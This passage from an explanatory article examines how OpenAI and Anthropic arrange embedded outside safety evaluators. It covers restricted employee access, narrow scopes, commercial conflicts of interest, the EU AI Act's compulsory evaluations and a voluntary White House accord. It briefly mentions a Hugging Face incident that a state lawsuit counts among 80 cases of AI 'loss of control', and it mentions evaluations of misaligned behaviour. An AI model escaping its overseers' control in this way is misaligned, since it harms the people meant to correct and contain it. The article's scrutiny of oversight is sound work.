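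The rule also can't help with remarks Apollo never hears. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An engineer who wanted to report a problem in confidence would probably hesitate to approach an assessor.

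### The promise of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what reviewers have missed. Access to messages can also help reviewers find what they have missed, because they can search without knowing in advance what to ask or whom to ask.

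The scopes leave out a whole subject as well. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed, which envisioned a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

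Some of the criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and he thinks the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched external auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why there were negotiations at all after Altman's promise.

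OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

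This reply explains why the first agreements might be cautious, but it doesn't show that they meet the promise. METR's position at Anthropic makes that fairly clear. METR has six people there with broad access to internal systems, and the published terms contain no fixed list of approved questions, while at OpenAI it will begin with one training run. Anthropic's example also suggests that a company can offer more even without an industry standard.

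The narrower agreements could still produce good evidence. METR can sample intermediate versions of the model from OpenAI's largest training run, read the monitoring records and design its own experiments, which may reveal more about that run than a month of general access would. But calling the result a review of OpenAI would be a mistake.

### Payment and commercial ties

A reviewer can have a financial interest in the company it reviews, as Accenture does with Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because it was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

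In addition to the fee arrangement, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude to large organisations. Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and to give tens of thousands of its developers Anthropic's coding tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, its parent company, Accenture, would have to explain it to its own clients.

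More than 100 researchers signed a public letter on 18 September that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, and the number of signatories later passed 200. Under its terms, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a leading AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business. Nothing in the announcements suggests that its fee depends on what Faculty finds. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". But the conflict of interest remains even if Faculty's staff are honest, because readers can't tell whether a mild report reflects the evidence or the business relationship.

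Accenture has some qualifications for the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic's argument that the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice. The partnership isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can appoint other evaluators, and readers could compare their findings with Faculty's.

Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which examines it, for more than five billion dollars and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but he thinks its assignment still looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are its main audience.

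METR, which takes no money from AI companies or their executives, comes closest to meeting the letter's conditions. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can pay its own staff. But critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Even without taking fees, METR still depends on companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. With pooled funding, companies would no longer pay their reviewers directly, but a company that could choose its reviewer or end the reviewer's access would keep its strongest influence.

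### Legal powers and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without the vendor's consent, either to investigate systemic risks or to follow up inadequate answers. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it sets the deadline for access. A vendor that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

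An expert appointed this way would not depend on the vendor for this assignment or the next one. But the Act also requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets, including source code. In a compulsory evaluation, the expert could therefore see material that METR can't see at Anthropic, while the public could still get only a heavily redacted account.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, creates no comparable power. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters reports that it does not specify how the evaluations should be conducted. This leaves the companies to decide who reviews them and what the reviewers can see and publish.

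ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. They may well be, because commitments this loose are easy to meet. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much more specific promise of employee-like access.

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also tested by agreement, examining the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent under a voluntary partnership. Early access helped the center's experts understand how the product worked, and they later found two new vulnerabilities in the released version. They at first thought that neither could be exploited, but further analysis, which a reviewer with a shorter agreement might not have done, showed otherwise.

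Investigators with legal powers have since become involved. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents and can make its employees testify under oath, whether or not they are on an approved list.
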